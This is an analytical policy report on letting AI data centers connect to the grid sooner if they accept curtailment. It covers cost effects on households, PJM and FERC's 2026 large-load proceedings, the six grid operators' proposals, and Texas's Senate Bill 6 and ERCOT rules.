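The last two rows are the closest match. Duke's savings are smaller, which is unsurprising because Ross and Ewing counted only data centers' flexibility, while Hledik and colleagues added batteries and other resources across the utility's territory. Duke's scenarios also include data centers that move work between regions, which companies have so far demonstrated only on a very small scale. The institute calls its findings "illustrative of broad trends".

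For a household with a monthly bill of $150, Duke's range is worth between 75 cents and $4.20. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to bills in Virginia by 2040, after inflation. The top of Duke's range would offset less than a third of the $14. Virginia households face an unusually large increase because the state has far more data centers than others.

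### Power plants that flexible data centers still need

*PJM CIFP Proposal* (PJM IMM, 2025), a memo from PJM's market monitor to PJM's members, attributes the region's tight capacity market "almost entirely" to large data centers, both existing and forecast. The monitor would require each large data center to bring its own new generation, to avoid what it calls a "massive wealth transfer" from other customers to the owners of power plants.

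The monitor would let data centers without their own supply connect if they accepted curtailment when the grid was stressed, according to Utility Dive. The alliance treats curtailment as a service that should be rewarded, but the monitor considers it the minimum obligation of a customer that has brought no capacity. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, has also proposed separate auctions for data centers that can't bring their own generation. These data centers would pay for new capacity under 15-year contracts, Utility Dive reported, and other customers' prices would not rise.

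The monitor's demand that data centers build power plants is reasonable for the firm part of their load, which stays on the grid at the peak. The mostly firm data centers that Brancucci and colleagues modeled in PJM still needed most of the new capacity that ordinary ones do. For the part that can reliably leave the grid at the peak, supporters of flexibility can rightly reply that it needs no capacity then, so requiring a power plant for it wastes money.

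Flexible data centers still use energy when they aren't being curtailed, and the grid has to run more expensive plants to supply them. If the new demand raises the market price by $1 per MWh in a region where other customers use an average of 100 GW, those customers pay $876 million more a year. Curtailing the data centers for 100 hours would barely change this. Building new wind, solar or gas plants could bring the price back down.

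The benefit also shrinks as more flexible sites connect. Evolved Energy Research, a modeling firm, finds that flexibility can help the grid manage today's bottlenecks but cannot replace building lines and power plants over the long term. Each additional flexible data center can raise costs for the others, which then have to cover longer shortages with more expensive equipment. A rule that offers every site the same reward would therefore overcompensate the later ones.

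### Lines that the utility builds later

An upgrade that the alliance counts as avoided may only be delayed. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), who work for the consultancy ICF, argue for flexibility in roughly these terms in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom*. SPP likewise offers conditional service on the assumption that the customer will eventually obtain firm service.

If a utility puts off a $300 million line for six years and its cost of capital is 7%, the delay is worth about $100 million today. If the line's price rises by 4% a year, the delay is worth about $47 million. A developer who receives credit for the whole $300 million would get between three and six times what the delay is worth, and other customers would have to fund the difference.

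Delaying a new line is worth more when demand is uncertain. If the data center's business fails in its fourth year, the utility may never need the line. By then, the utility also has four years of meter readings, which are better evidence of demand than a connection application. From a household's point of view, this is one of the strongest arguments for conditional connections, and it applies even if the site never reduces the average rate.

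### Costs left behind by data centers that fail

Consumer advocates worry that other customers will have to pay for equipment whose intended customer never arrives or leaves early, which economists call stranded costs. Suppose a utility builds the $300 million line and the data center closes. At 10% a year for financing and upkeep, the line costs $30 million a year. Spreading that over the 13 million MWh that the utility in the Brattle example sells to existing customers adds 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.6%, to the average rate.

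The dispute in PJM is about power plants as well as power lines. In August, PJM proposed a backstop auction to buy capacity for an expected shortfall, citing data center demand that could grow by 70 GW by 2038. Maryland's official advocate for ratepayers responded that the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

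In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay its regular December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Their argument is strong for projects that are still only plans, but weaker for data centers already under construction, which will need power whether or not PJM has bought capacity for them.

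Flexibility reduces this risk when it lets the utility build less or later. Hledik and colleagues note that operators can add batteries and similar resources in small steps as demand appears, which is hard to do with a large power plant. But flexibility gives no protection once the utility has committed to the upgrade. Protection after that point requires a contract with a minimum monthly payment, an early exit fee, and collateral that the utility can collect if the developer goes bankrupt. The alliance's four principles include none of these terms.

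### Who goes first

Suppose a factory has waited two years for 100 MW of firm service at a substation that needs an upgrade. A data center applies for the same amount, offers to curtail its use, and opens within a year. The factory's owner will see this as jumping the queue.

If the data center uses only capacity that would otherwise stand idle, and gives it up when the factory connects, the factory loses nothing. But the factory could lose if the utility's engineers postpone its study to do the data center's, or if the data center converts to firm service first and takes the capacity that the upgrade adds. The utility could prevent the first problem by charging fast-track applicants for extra engineers, and the second by letting firm applicants keep their place in line for permanent capacity.

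Wiseman and McHale (2026) argue in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that large loads strain the legal ban on undue discrimination and raise the question of how to rank customers for connection. A conditional service open to anyone who can meet its terms is easier to defend than one reserved for data centers. But even an open service favors companies that can afford batteries, and a hospital or a chemical plant may have no safe way to cut its power use.

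*Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, proposes a stricter alternative, in which utilities would serve a new data center only if it committed to flexible operations that reduce system costs. Because all new data centers would face the same duty, flexible ones would lose their advantage over others. The proposal would also remove the reward that the alliance wants, and a developer whose tenants need constant power might have to build elsewhere.

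### Who should pay for upgrades

The alliance wants interconnection costs to reflect a data center's "actual system impacts and benefits". Most Americans in both parties prefer a simpler rule, in which developers pay for the upgrades their data centers need. In comments to FERC, the conservative environmental group ACC (2025) similarly asked that large loads pay only for the network upgrades their connection requires.

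The two rules often produce the same bill. If the 300 MW site can operate with 200 MW of firm service and the utility never builds the third line, the site pays nothing for the line under either rule. The simple rule already rewards flexibility, because a customer who needs fewer upgrades gets a smaller bill. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* fairly objects that utilities often study a site's load, batteries and generators as if all of them drew their maximum from the grid at once, and that cost rules then assume the solution is to build more equipment. A developer who pays for every upgrade in such a study may pay for equipment that nobody needs. Utilities can fix this by improving their studies, without changing who pays for upgrades.

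The rules differ when the utility does build something. Suppose the third line costs $300 million and can carry 500 MW, of which the site needs 100 MW. Under the simple rule, the site pays for all of it, and later customers use the remaining 400 MW at no charge. Under the alliance's principle, the site might pay a fifth, or $60 million. It then matters who covers the other $240 million. If other customers pay and no later data center arrives, they will have paid for a line they didn't need. A fairer arrangement would have the first data center pay in full and collect refunds from later customers as they connect, so its developer carries the risk that nobody else comes.

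Credits for benefits such as ramping capability need similar care, because other customers pay for them. The developer and the utility know far more than a consumer advocate about what the utility would otherwise have built, and both may gain from a generous estimate of the benefit. Harvard ELI's proposal to put data centers on public tariffs instead of special contracts would at least let outsiders check the estimate.

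Neither rule covers every cost. Regulators can usually trace a substation or a short line to one data center, but regional upgrades serve many customers in several states, as *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) found in examining Google's deal with AES Indiana. Advocates from five states complained in July that FERC's order to PJM had left the cost of network upgrades unresolved (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Even a data center that pays for all the wires it uses can raise the capacity price for other customers.

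The simple rule is the better starting point because households don't have to rely on anyone's estimate of avoided costs. The alliance's principle could improve on it in some cases if regulators give credits only for benefits they can confirm with meter data, and take the credits back when a site fails to curtail or needs the upgrade after all.

### Data centers that leave the grid altogether

Sivaram argues that if developers can't get a grid connection, they will build off-grid campuses with their own power plants, "inevitably raising costs for everyone else". He says costs would rise because the campuses compete with utilities for turbines and transformers, and because the grid loses customers whose payments could hold rates down. He cites no study for either reason.

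The argument about equipment is plausible, since an off-grid site has to cover its own breakdowns. A 300 MW campus might install eight 50 MW turbines, or 400 MW, so that it can lose two and keep running. A grid that holds a 15% reserve needs about 345 MW for the same firm load, because its customers share spare plants. If the site has only 200 MW of firm service, the grid needs 230 MW. When manufacturers can't make turbines any faster, the turbines that go to the campus are unavailable to the grid.

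But many flexible data centers would buy turbines too. If the site with 200 MW of firm service installs 100 MW of gas generation to keep running during curtailments, the total is 330 MW, nearly as much as a fully firm site needs. The alliance's technology-neutral rules allow this. The advantage over an off-grid campus is large only if the site mainly slows its computing or uses batteries.

The argument about lost revenue depends on the cost of serving the campus. In the Brattle example, flexible customers produce a surplus of $70 million a year, so other customers would be worse off if they left, while inflexible customers cause a shortfall of $50 million, so their leaving would help. In PJM, an off-grid campus also adds nothing to the demand that sets the capacity price. It can still raise that price by taking turbines that would otherwise have served the grid, but it can avoid this by using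 equipment that utilities would not have bought, such as small engines or fuel cells.

Off-grid campuses may therefore raise costs for others where turbines are scarce and the local grid has spare capacity, but lower them where the grid is short of capacity, so Sivaram's "inevitably" is too strong. He also compares an off-grid campus with a flexible data center on the grid, but regulators face a different choice if the developer would otherwise have taken firm service.

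## What federal regulators and regional grid operators have done

Three months before the alliance launched, FERC told the six grid operators it regulates to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. All six proposed new rules in November 2026, and FERC had not decided on them by early December. Several proposals would let a data center connect early if it accepts curtailment, which is the alliance's central request.

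### From the Energy Department's request to six orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The law lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC, but the commission decides whether to adopt it. The department wanted standard procedures and agreements across the country. It also proposed that FERC take jurisdiction over every large load connecting to the transmission facilities FERC regulates, National Law Review reports.

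Much of the future alliance joined the debate that followed. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC's order to PJM, lists Emerald AI, Google and 11 of the 18 launch partners as commenters, some of them through affiliates or joint filings. The alliance's predecessor, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, also commented. FERC cited it and Emerald AI as arguing that flexible loads can adjust their use quickly and verifiably, and may defer or reduce the need for upgrades.

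FERC chose to act region by region instead of writing a national rule. In a statement attached to the order, its chairman, Laura Swett, said that the regions differ too much for a single set of rules and that rulemaking takes too long. FERC began work on its last major reform of power plant interconnection in July 2021, and the reform was still not fully in place in June 2026. Commissioner Judy Chang pointed out a drawback of the regional approach, which is that the rules for individual cases limit FERC's informal discussions with outsiders, including the state regulators whose decisions affect the same utilities.

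### What a show cause order does

A grid operator's tariff sets its rates and terms, and the Federal Power Act provides two ways to change it. Under section 205, the operator proposes a change, and FERC accepts it if it is just and reasonable. Under section 206, FERC can start the case itself, but it has to find the existing tariff unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before it can impose a replacement.

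A show cause order opens a case of the second kind. On June 18, 2026, FERC told PJM and the utilities that own its lines that PJM's tariff "appears to be" unjust and unreasonable, and gave them 60 days to reply. They could argue that the tariff was acceptable, or explain what changes would fix it if FERC decided otherwise. The other five orders made the same kind of preliminary finding, according to Day Pitney's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to Six RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Integration* (2026). FERC can drop a preliminary finding after it considers the reply.

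FERC preferred that the operators write their own proposals under section 205, and it offered to pause a case for up to 90 days while an operator prepared one. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, which he called "not a threat" but a duty (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). In August, FERC moved the deadline to November 16 for five operators and November 20 for SPP, according to the investment newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

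### What FERC found missing

PJM had forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers would account for 30 GW of the growth. Yet its tariff had no separate category for large loads and no clear process for studying them. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. It thought the study of a large load should take no more than 60 to 90 days and end with an estimate of the cost and construction time of any upgrades.

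To discourage speculative requests, FERC suggested a nonrefundable fee, financial commitments or milestones that become more demanding at each stage, and a duty to disclose similar requests for the same customer. It also wanted engineers to consider ways to get more capacity from existing lines, such as adjusting line ratings for the weather, before choosing conventional upgrades. Supporters told FERC that these technologies can often add capacity within one to three years. Using them could make flexibility less necessary in some places, as the test by Brancucci and colleagues suggested.

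FERC was concerned that PJM could not require hourly forecasts, live operating data or equipment that lets PJM disconnect a large load remotely. FERC proposed these requirements for all large loads, because sudden changes at any of them can disturb the grid. The requirements would also give PJM much of what it needs to check and enforce a promise to curtail.

The Ohio cooperative Buckeye Power told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's area, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. FERC proposed "cost recovery agreements" that would require a minimum payment, backed by collateral, even if the data center never opened. FERC's preliminary finding applies to the transmission customer, which is usually the data center's utility, although the law firm White & Case describes these as agreements with the large load customers.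 If the data center failed, the utility would still owe the money, and it would need a separate contract with the data center to avoid passing the cost on to its other customers.

The last gap concerned new power plants built to serve a nearby data center. If a plant's output follows the data center's demand, little extra power flows over the wider grid, so engineers may need to study only the local effects. FERC thought PJM should have a faster study for such plants, as SPP already does.

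### What FERC said about flexible data centers

FERC defined a flexible large load as one that is "willing and able" to limit what it draws from the transmission system under certain conditions. It made two preliminary findings about these customers. PJM's study process did not properly recognize their flexibility, although this might reduce the upgrades they need. PJM also had no transmission services designed for customers who could limit their use. FERC asked PJM to explain why its tariff was acceptable without three such services, or to propose them:

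- interim non-firm service, which lasts while the utility builds upgrades;
- firm contract demand service, which permanently guarantees a set number of megawatts;
- non-firm contract demand service, which permanently allows a set number of megawatts without guaranteeing them.

With interim service, the 300 MW site could open at full size and accept curtailment until the third line was ready. With firm contract demand, it could permanently reserve 200 MW and supply the other 100 MW from its own generators, so the utility might never need to build the line. The permanent options go further than SPP's conditional service, which is temporary. A site using any of the three services would need controls or protective equipment to limit its draw to the approved level.

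FERC had already told PJM in December 2025 to create these services for co-located loads, meaning data centers that connect on a power plant's side of its grid connection. In June it considered extending them to flexible data centers anywhere on the network.

Sivaram wrote in September that FERC had told grid operators to accommodate flexible loads, while Axios reported that it had told them to examine options. Axios's description is closer to the legal effect, because the operators could still defend their existing tariffs. But FERC did more than ask for a review, since it had already provisionally concluded that the lack of such services was unjust. The commissioners differed in emphasis. David Rosner wrote that the orders "promote flexible transmission services" in every region, while Chang described a "potential extension" of those services. White & Case reads the orders as an instruction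 to develop the services, which is stronger than FERC's wording.

FERC also repeated its view that customers should be able to choose a service that fits how they use the grid, so that their charges match the benefits they receive. This is similar to the alliance's principle on costs. But FERC did not propose letting flexible customers move ahead of earlier applicants. It also asked how planners should prepare when they can't predict which service customers will choose.

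### Where FERC's authority ends

A data center that buys electricity from its local utility is a retail customer, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. States also decide which companies may sell power to the data center and where it can be built.

FERC regulates the transmission service that a utility needs to supply a new data center. Before providing that service, PJM or the owner of the lines has to study whether the network can carry the power and which upgrades it needs. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC also regulates. FERC therefore concluded that it alone has authority over the study. It relied partly on Supreme Court decisions that let it regulate both interstate transmission for some retail customers and practices that directly affect wholesale rates.

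This claim is narrower than the Energy Department's proposal. Chang said that FERC was not pursuing the broad jurisdiction the department had proposed, and the commission did not decide what authority it has over other parts of the connection process. FERC has a more direct role where a state or utility lets retail customers buy transmission separately from electricity, because the data center can then be a transmission customer itself.

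An agreement to curtail may need approval from two regulators. FERC can let PJM offer interruptible transmission service, but the state commission controls what the utility promises the data center. If the retail contract guarantees 300 MW and the transmission service guarantees only 200 MW, the utility can't honor both when the line is overloaded.

Congress could change this boundary by amending the Federal Power Act. Bills on large loads were pending in both the House and Senate in September 2026. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

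### FERC's rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

When FERC issued its June order, PJM was considering an approach it called "connect-and-manage" for large loads that connect without bringing matching new generation, and a voluntary path for customers that brought their own power plants. PJM later asked FERC to approve an interim service with curtailment and rules for customers to "bring your own new capacity".

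On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan. According to Howland, the commission found that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

The jurisdictional problem arises because PJM wanted to ration a shortage of generation, while FERC's clearest authority is over transmission. States largely decide how utilities obtain enough power for their retail customers. A federal tariff that makes certain retail customers lose power first because nobody has built plants for them comes close to setting the terms of their retail service. A rule that limits a site's draw to protect an overloaded transmission line is more closely tied to FERC's authority.

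The Federal Power Act prohibits undue discrimination, which generally means treating similar customers differently without a good reason. If one 100 MW data center opened in 2025 and another opens on the same street in 2027, both add 100 MW to the peak, but a rule aimed at new loads would curtail only the second. PJM could argue that the region had enough capacity when the first one connected. The newer customer could reply that both use the same amount of capacity today and that the shortage has many causes, including the retirement of old plants.

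The rejected plan also differed from the alliance's proposal, though a data center might use the same batteries and software under either. The alliance wants developers to be able to choose between waiting for firm service and connecting sooner with a duty to curtail. Under PJM's plan, a developer that wanted firm service would have faced curtailment unless it brought enough new generation, even if it was willing to wait for every line upgrade.

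FERC's rejection is therefore not a judgment against voluntary flexibility. Four months earlier, it had approved SPP's conditional service and criticized PJM for not offering flexible loads more options. But the distinction between voluntary and mandatory curtailment is less clear when a region is short of power for years, because a developer who can get firm service only in 2034 has little choice about curtailment in 2027.

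### Six operators filed, on different days

Six grid operators filed proposals in November, though published counts vary. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counts five, while Gayed counts six and gives a docket number for each filing. Five operators filed by their deadline of November 16. SPP, which had four more days, filed its package on November 18 and 19, and Patel's article appeared on the 19th.

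| Grid operator | Filed | What would trigger curtailment of non-firm loads |
|---|---|---|
| ISO New England | November 13 | A local price above $250 per MWh |
| PJM | November 16 | An order from PJM, with five minutes to comply |
| MISO | November 16 | A price of $100 per MWh |
| New York ISO | November 16 | A price of $200 per MWh |
| California ISO | November 16 | No set price |
| SPP | November 18–19 | A price of $25 per MWh |

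New England's figure comes from the grid operator's summary. The other prices and PJM's five-minute rule come from Gayed, who relies on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Baker Botts notes that California's operator doesn't offer the traditional kinds of transmission service that the others do, so California fits the comparison poorly.

SPP's $25 trigger is hard to interpret. Wholesale prices are often above $25, so a data center that shut down whenever they passed that level could be idle for much of the year. A cryptocurrency mine might accept this, but few AI developers would. The figure may apply to SPP's planned service for price-responsive loads, which SPP meant to file by November 16, according to Climate Solutions Law. If so, readers could infer little from it about the conditional service that SPP already offers.

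The three operators with the clearest terms would handle the path to firm service differently. SPP's column describes its current rules, which Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) summarizes.

| | ISO New England | PJM | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study time | 90 days, or longer for complex cases | 12 months, together with power plants | 90 days |
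| Temporary non-firm service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent non-firm service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on temporary service | Seven years or completion of upgrades, whichever is later | Completion of upgrades | Seven years |
| Route to firm service | Finish upgrades and add new capacity | Finish upgrades | Finish upgrades and secure enough generation |

The size thresholds are more alike. New England proposes a threshold of 50 MW for sites connected above 60 kilovolts, and SPP's is 50 MW for sites connected above 69 kilovolts. PJM's separate ride-through proposal also starts at 50 MW. New England's application process would open on June 1, 2027, while SPP's conditional service has been available since July 1, 2026.

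### New England's price trigger

ISO New England would cut some or all power to interim and non-firm customers when their local price exceeded $250 per MWh, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the operator's documents, *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). The region's price currently exceeds that level in about 1% of hours, or roughly 88 a year. If the 300 MW site had to give up its conditional 100 MW during all of those hours, it would lose 8,800 MWh, or about 0.33% of the electricity it could use in a year.

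A local price protects a power line better than a regional price does. If power at $40 per MWh can't reach a neighborhood because the line into it is full, a nearby plant that costs $300 per MWh may have to run instead. The local price then rises toward $300, and the data center has to cut its draw even if power is cheap everywhere else. This works only for lines whose limits are factored into market prices, so some local equipment could still need a separate limit.

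The 1% figure reflects recent prices and does not cap future curtailment, so a lender would still face the uncertainty of an uncapped contract. Both new data centers and a winter with scarce natural gas would raise prices.

New England's interim service is also safer for developers than SPP's because they would not lose it if a line was late. The service would last for seven years or until the utility finished the necessary upgrades, whichever took longer.

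To get firm service, a customer would need both finished upgrades and new generating capacity. The capacity requirement, called "bring your own new capacity", is the harder one to meet. The operator would not count interim and non-firm loads when setting how much capacity the region has to buy, so other customers would not pay for power plants to serve those loads at the peak. Sparing other customers that expense is one of the best arguments for flexible data centers. But a customer who can't find new capacity would have to accept curtailment, so choosing non-firm service would be less voluntary than it first appears.

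FERC had rejected PJM's rules of the same name a month earlier, so this part of New England's proposal may be the most legally difficult. The operator has some local support, because the region's transmission owners and its organization of market participants joined the filing. They plan to keep discussing the capacity requirement in 2027.

New England would also stop large loads from subtracting on-site generation from their demand. A 300 MW site with 100 MW of generators would count as 300 MW. This protects the grid if the generators fail, but a developer might have to pay for service it expects to use rarely. Firm contract demand could solve this problem if the site has equipment that reliably limits its draw from the grid to 200 MW.

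### PJM's one-year joint study

PJM proposes to study large loads and new power plants together in a 12-month cycle, which Gayed says is about twice as fast as its current process. A joint study can avoid unnecessary grid upgrades. If a 300 MW data center and a 300 MW power plant plan to connect near each other, separate studies might require upgrades to bring power to one and carry it away from the other. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that a PJM study of one of its projects had left out expected nearby demand and assigned the project upgrades so costly that it was canceled.

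But 12 months is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for a large load study. FERC also suggested accepting requests continuously, while a combined cycle could make a data center wait for the next round. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that PJM's proposal would slow both new generation and customer connections. He directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents corporate energy buyers. His concern is plausible because a delay or design change at one power plant could force engineers to redo results for the data centers studied with it.

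PJM would offer all three services FERC named to any qualifying large load. Customers who use them would have five minutes to comply with an order to curtail, Gayed reports. One failure to comply would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.

The London cluster cut its power well within five minutes, but the Phoenix test allowed 15 minutes and would not have met this standard. SPP limits large loads to changing their draw by 20 MW per minute unless it directs otherwise. At that rate, a 100 MW cut takes five minutes and a 200 MW cut takes ten. If PJM adopts a similar ramp limit, it will need an exception for curtailment.

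The penalties should deter an owner from ignoring an order. A 120-day suspension of the conditional 100 MW at the 300 MW site would cost its owner up to $432 million, at the revenue assumed earlier.

An honest owner could still lose the service. If failures are independent and never expire from a site's record, a site that responds correctly 99% of the time and faces 15 events a year for seven years has about a 28% chance of failing at least twice. A lender may find that risk harder to accept than the curtailment. PJM could reduce the risk by forgiving old failures or small shortfalls, without weakening the penalty for deliberate failures.

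### What the alliance would get

PJM and New England come closest to granting what the alliance asked for. Both would define a customer's curtailment duties before it connects and let it start using the grid before the upgrades are finished. They would also offer permanent non-firm service, which the alliance did not specifically request. The non-firm loads in the New York and MISO proposals would face similar duties, with different price triggers.

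None of the reported terms gives flexible customers a faster study than other large loads. In PJM, the customer would first have to get through the 12-month study, so flexibility would help most where the upgrades take several years.

The proposals fall well short of the common standard the alliance wants. A company with sites in New York, New England and PJM would have to program its software to respond to two different prices and one direct order. Some variation is reasonable because prices and local shortages differ, but operators could still agree on how to test a site, send it instructions and measure its response.

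The alliance would get only part of its request on costs. New England's capacity rule and the contract demand services reflect a flexible customer's lower need for the grid. Other operators focus more on making large customers pay. MISO would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and hold customers responsible for upgrades even if they never built their sites, according to Gayed. That fee could discourage a small speculator, but a developer planning a site worth billions could afford to apply in several places.

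SPP would limit the upgrade costs it spreads across the region to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, so the $25 million limit would apply to any load above 50 MW. If the 300 MW site needed a $300 million line, at least $275 million would have to come from other sources. This limit is closer to the rule that most Americans favor than to the alliance's proposal to pay for wider benefits.

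### The decisions FERC faces

FERC normally has 60 days to act on a section 205 proposal, so the first decisions are likely in mid-January 2027. It can take longer if it asks an operator for more information. Under section 205, FERC can accept a proposal, request limited changes or reject it, but it can't replace the proposal with a very different plan. To do that, it would have to return to the cases it opened in June and make a final finding that the existing tariff is unlawful.

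FERC has to judge whether PJM's 12-month study is fast enough and whether New England can require new capacity from customers who want firm service. It also has to decide how far a federal tariff can penalize a retail customer who fails to curtail. If FERC approves the transmission service but leaves the penalty to the states, data centers in the same grid operator's region could have different duties depending on their state.

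Even if FERC accepts all six proposals, large parts of the country will have no new federal rules. Swett wrote that the six operators cover nearly two-thirds of the load subject to FERC-regulated rates. National Law Review notes that FERC took no action outside their territory. Most of the Southeast and much of the West are outside that territory. Swett encouraged utilities there to submit their own proposals and did not rule out a national rule later. For now, a developer in those areas has to negotiate with the local utility.

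## Texas and local utilities

Utilities and grid operators outside FERC's jurisdiction can offer flexible data centers an earlier connection without waiting for FERC's decisions. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, has been writing rules to do so, although the governor has halted new approvals. ERCOT had an estimated 474 GW of connection requests by early August. In California, the city of Santa Clara's utility has a smaller program, set up with Emerald AI.

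### Why FERC does not regulate most of the Texas grid

The Federal Power Act covers transmission and wholesale sales in interstate commerce. In most of the country, power from many states mixes on the same network, so nearly every high-voltage line counts as interstate. Texas utilities avoided the Act's coverage by keeping their lines within the state. ERCOT's network exchanges power with its neighbors only through a few converter stations, under federal orders that leave its rates and interconnection rules to Texas.

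ERCOT serves about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas are on other grids, so a data center near Beaumont would connect under MISO's federal tariff. FERC's authority over reliability extends to ERCOT, so NERC's planned standards for computing loads would apply there too.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees the grid operator, ERCOT, and regulates the utilities that own the power lines, so it can approve both ERCOT's rules and the utilities' terms. The legislature can change both. By contrast, PJM's curtailment plan failed partly because FERC thought it intruded on the states' authority.

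### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The legislature used that power in 2025 when it passed Senate Bill 6, which covers customers with at least 75 MW of demand at one site. The commission may set a lower threshold. Before a utility connects such a customer after December 31, 2025, it must have a procedure and equipment to cut the customer's load during emergency load shedding. The law exempts some critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

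A separate provision covers sites whose backup generators can supply at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used up most of its other options in an emergency, it can have the utility order such a site to run its generators or reduce its draw. The law also requires ERCOT to buy voluntary reductions from large customers through competitive bidding, with at least 24 hours' notice before an expected emergency. Customers who already cut back in response to wholesale prices can't sell the same reduction in this program.

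ERCOT rarely orders emergency load shedding in Texas. It did so four times between 1989 and 2021, and the last of these outages, during the winter storm of February 2021, lasted about 70 hours. A 300 MW data center that lost all its grid power for 70 hours would lose 21,000 MWh, five times the 4,200 MWh that the conditional site in the earlier example loses in a typical year. But such a long outage might not happen again for a decade, and most large data centers have generators.

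The law gives the data center nothing in return for this duty. The site is still a firm customer, so planners must provide for its full 300 MW at the peak. The duty does help other customers. If ERCOT had to shed 5 GW while new data centers were drawing 2 GW, utilities could cut up to 2 GW of the data centers' load and black out fewer homes.

To shorten the queue, Senate Bill 6 also requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas.

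Large customers in Texas can already save money by cutting their demand at the peak. The state bases their transmission charges on what they draw during the 15-minute interval of highest total demand in each month from June to September. If the charge is $70,000 per MW a year, a site that cuts 100 MW in all four intervals saves $7 million. Senate Bill 6 required the commission to review this method, because when some customers avoid the charge, others pay more for the same lines. Cutting demand in these intervals doesn't get a customer connected sooner, and the intervals may not coincide with the hours when a particular line is overloaded.

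### Connecting sooner as a controllable load

ERCOT's other approach does reward flexibility. In September, Sivaram wrote that ERCOT was "finalizing rules letting controllable data centers connect sooner". A controllable load follows the grid operator's dispatch instructions, much as a power plant does. Texas has had this category for years, and bitcoin miners have been among its main users.

About every five minutes, ERCOT's dispatch software calculates the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line, then sends each power plant an output target. The owner of a controllable load submits the highest price it will pay for power, and the software sends the load a limit on how much it may draw.

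Suppose the 300 MW site bids $1,500 per MWh, the amount its computing earns in the earlier examples, for its conditional 100 MW. One of its two lines fails on a hot afternoon. If a power plant on the site's side of the bottleneck can relieve the remaining line for $300 per MWh, the software runs that plant and the site keeps computing. If that isn't enough, the local price rises, and the software lowers the site's limit once the price reaches $1,500. As in New England's proposal, this protects the line only if the software uses the price at the site's location.

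New England's proposal would cut every non-firm site at $250 per MWh, whatever its computing was worth. Under the Texas method, each owner can choose a price, so a site doing work that can wait could bid $200 and stop first. But every owner might bid as high as the rules allow. The software would then have little basis for choosing between sites, and ERCOT would need another rule for dividing the cuts.

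Five-minute dispatch can also accommodate slower sites, because the software accounts for how fast each resource can change. The Phoenix cluster needed 15 minutes to ramp down. A site with the same limitation could shed 100 MW in three five-minute steps of about 33 MW each, if the line could withstand the overload for that long.

How much sooner such a site would connect depends on a new study process. On June 18, the Texas commission approved a plan for ERCOT to study large loads in groups. The first group will be called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). When utilities study applicants one at a time, each new project can change the results for its neighbors and force engineers to start again. A group study lets them compare all the requests with the lines' capacity.

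The commission also needed a better estimate of real demand. ERCOT's forecasts implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). ERCOT said the flood of data center requests had made those forecasts wrong.

If a group study finds room for only 200 MW of the 300 MW site, the new rules might let a controllable customer use the other 100 MW whenever the lines can carry it. As with other conditional connections, the customer wouldn't have to wait years for a new line to be built. This wouldn't necessarily shorten the study, because ERCOT has to finish it before knowing how much of the site's demand the lines can carry. ERCOT had not finished the rules when Sivaram described them, so a developer could not yet count on a particular number of megawatts or an opening date.

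### The pause on new connections

In early August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the queue (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). ERCOT delayed Batch Zero as a result (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

The audit also requires applicants to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and the state could deny grid access to those that don't (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20% of planned US data center capacity at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

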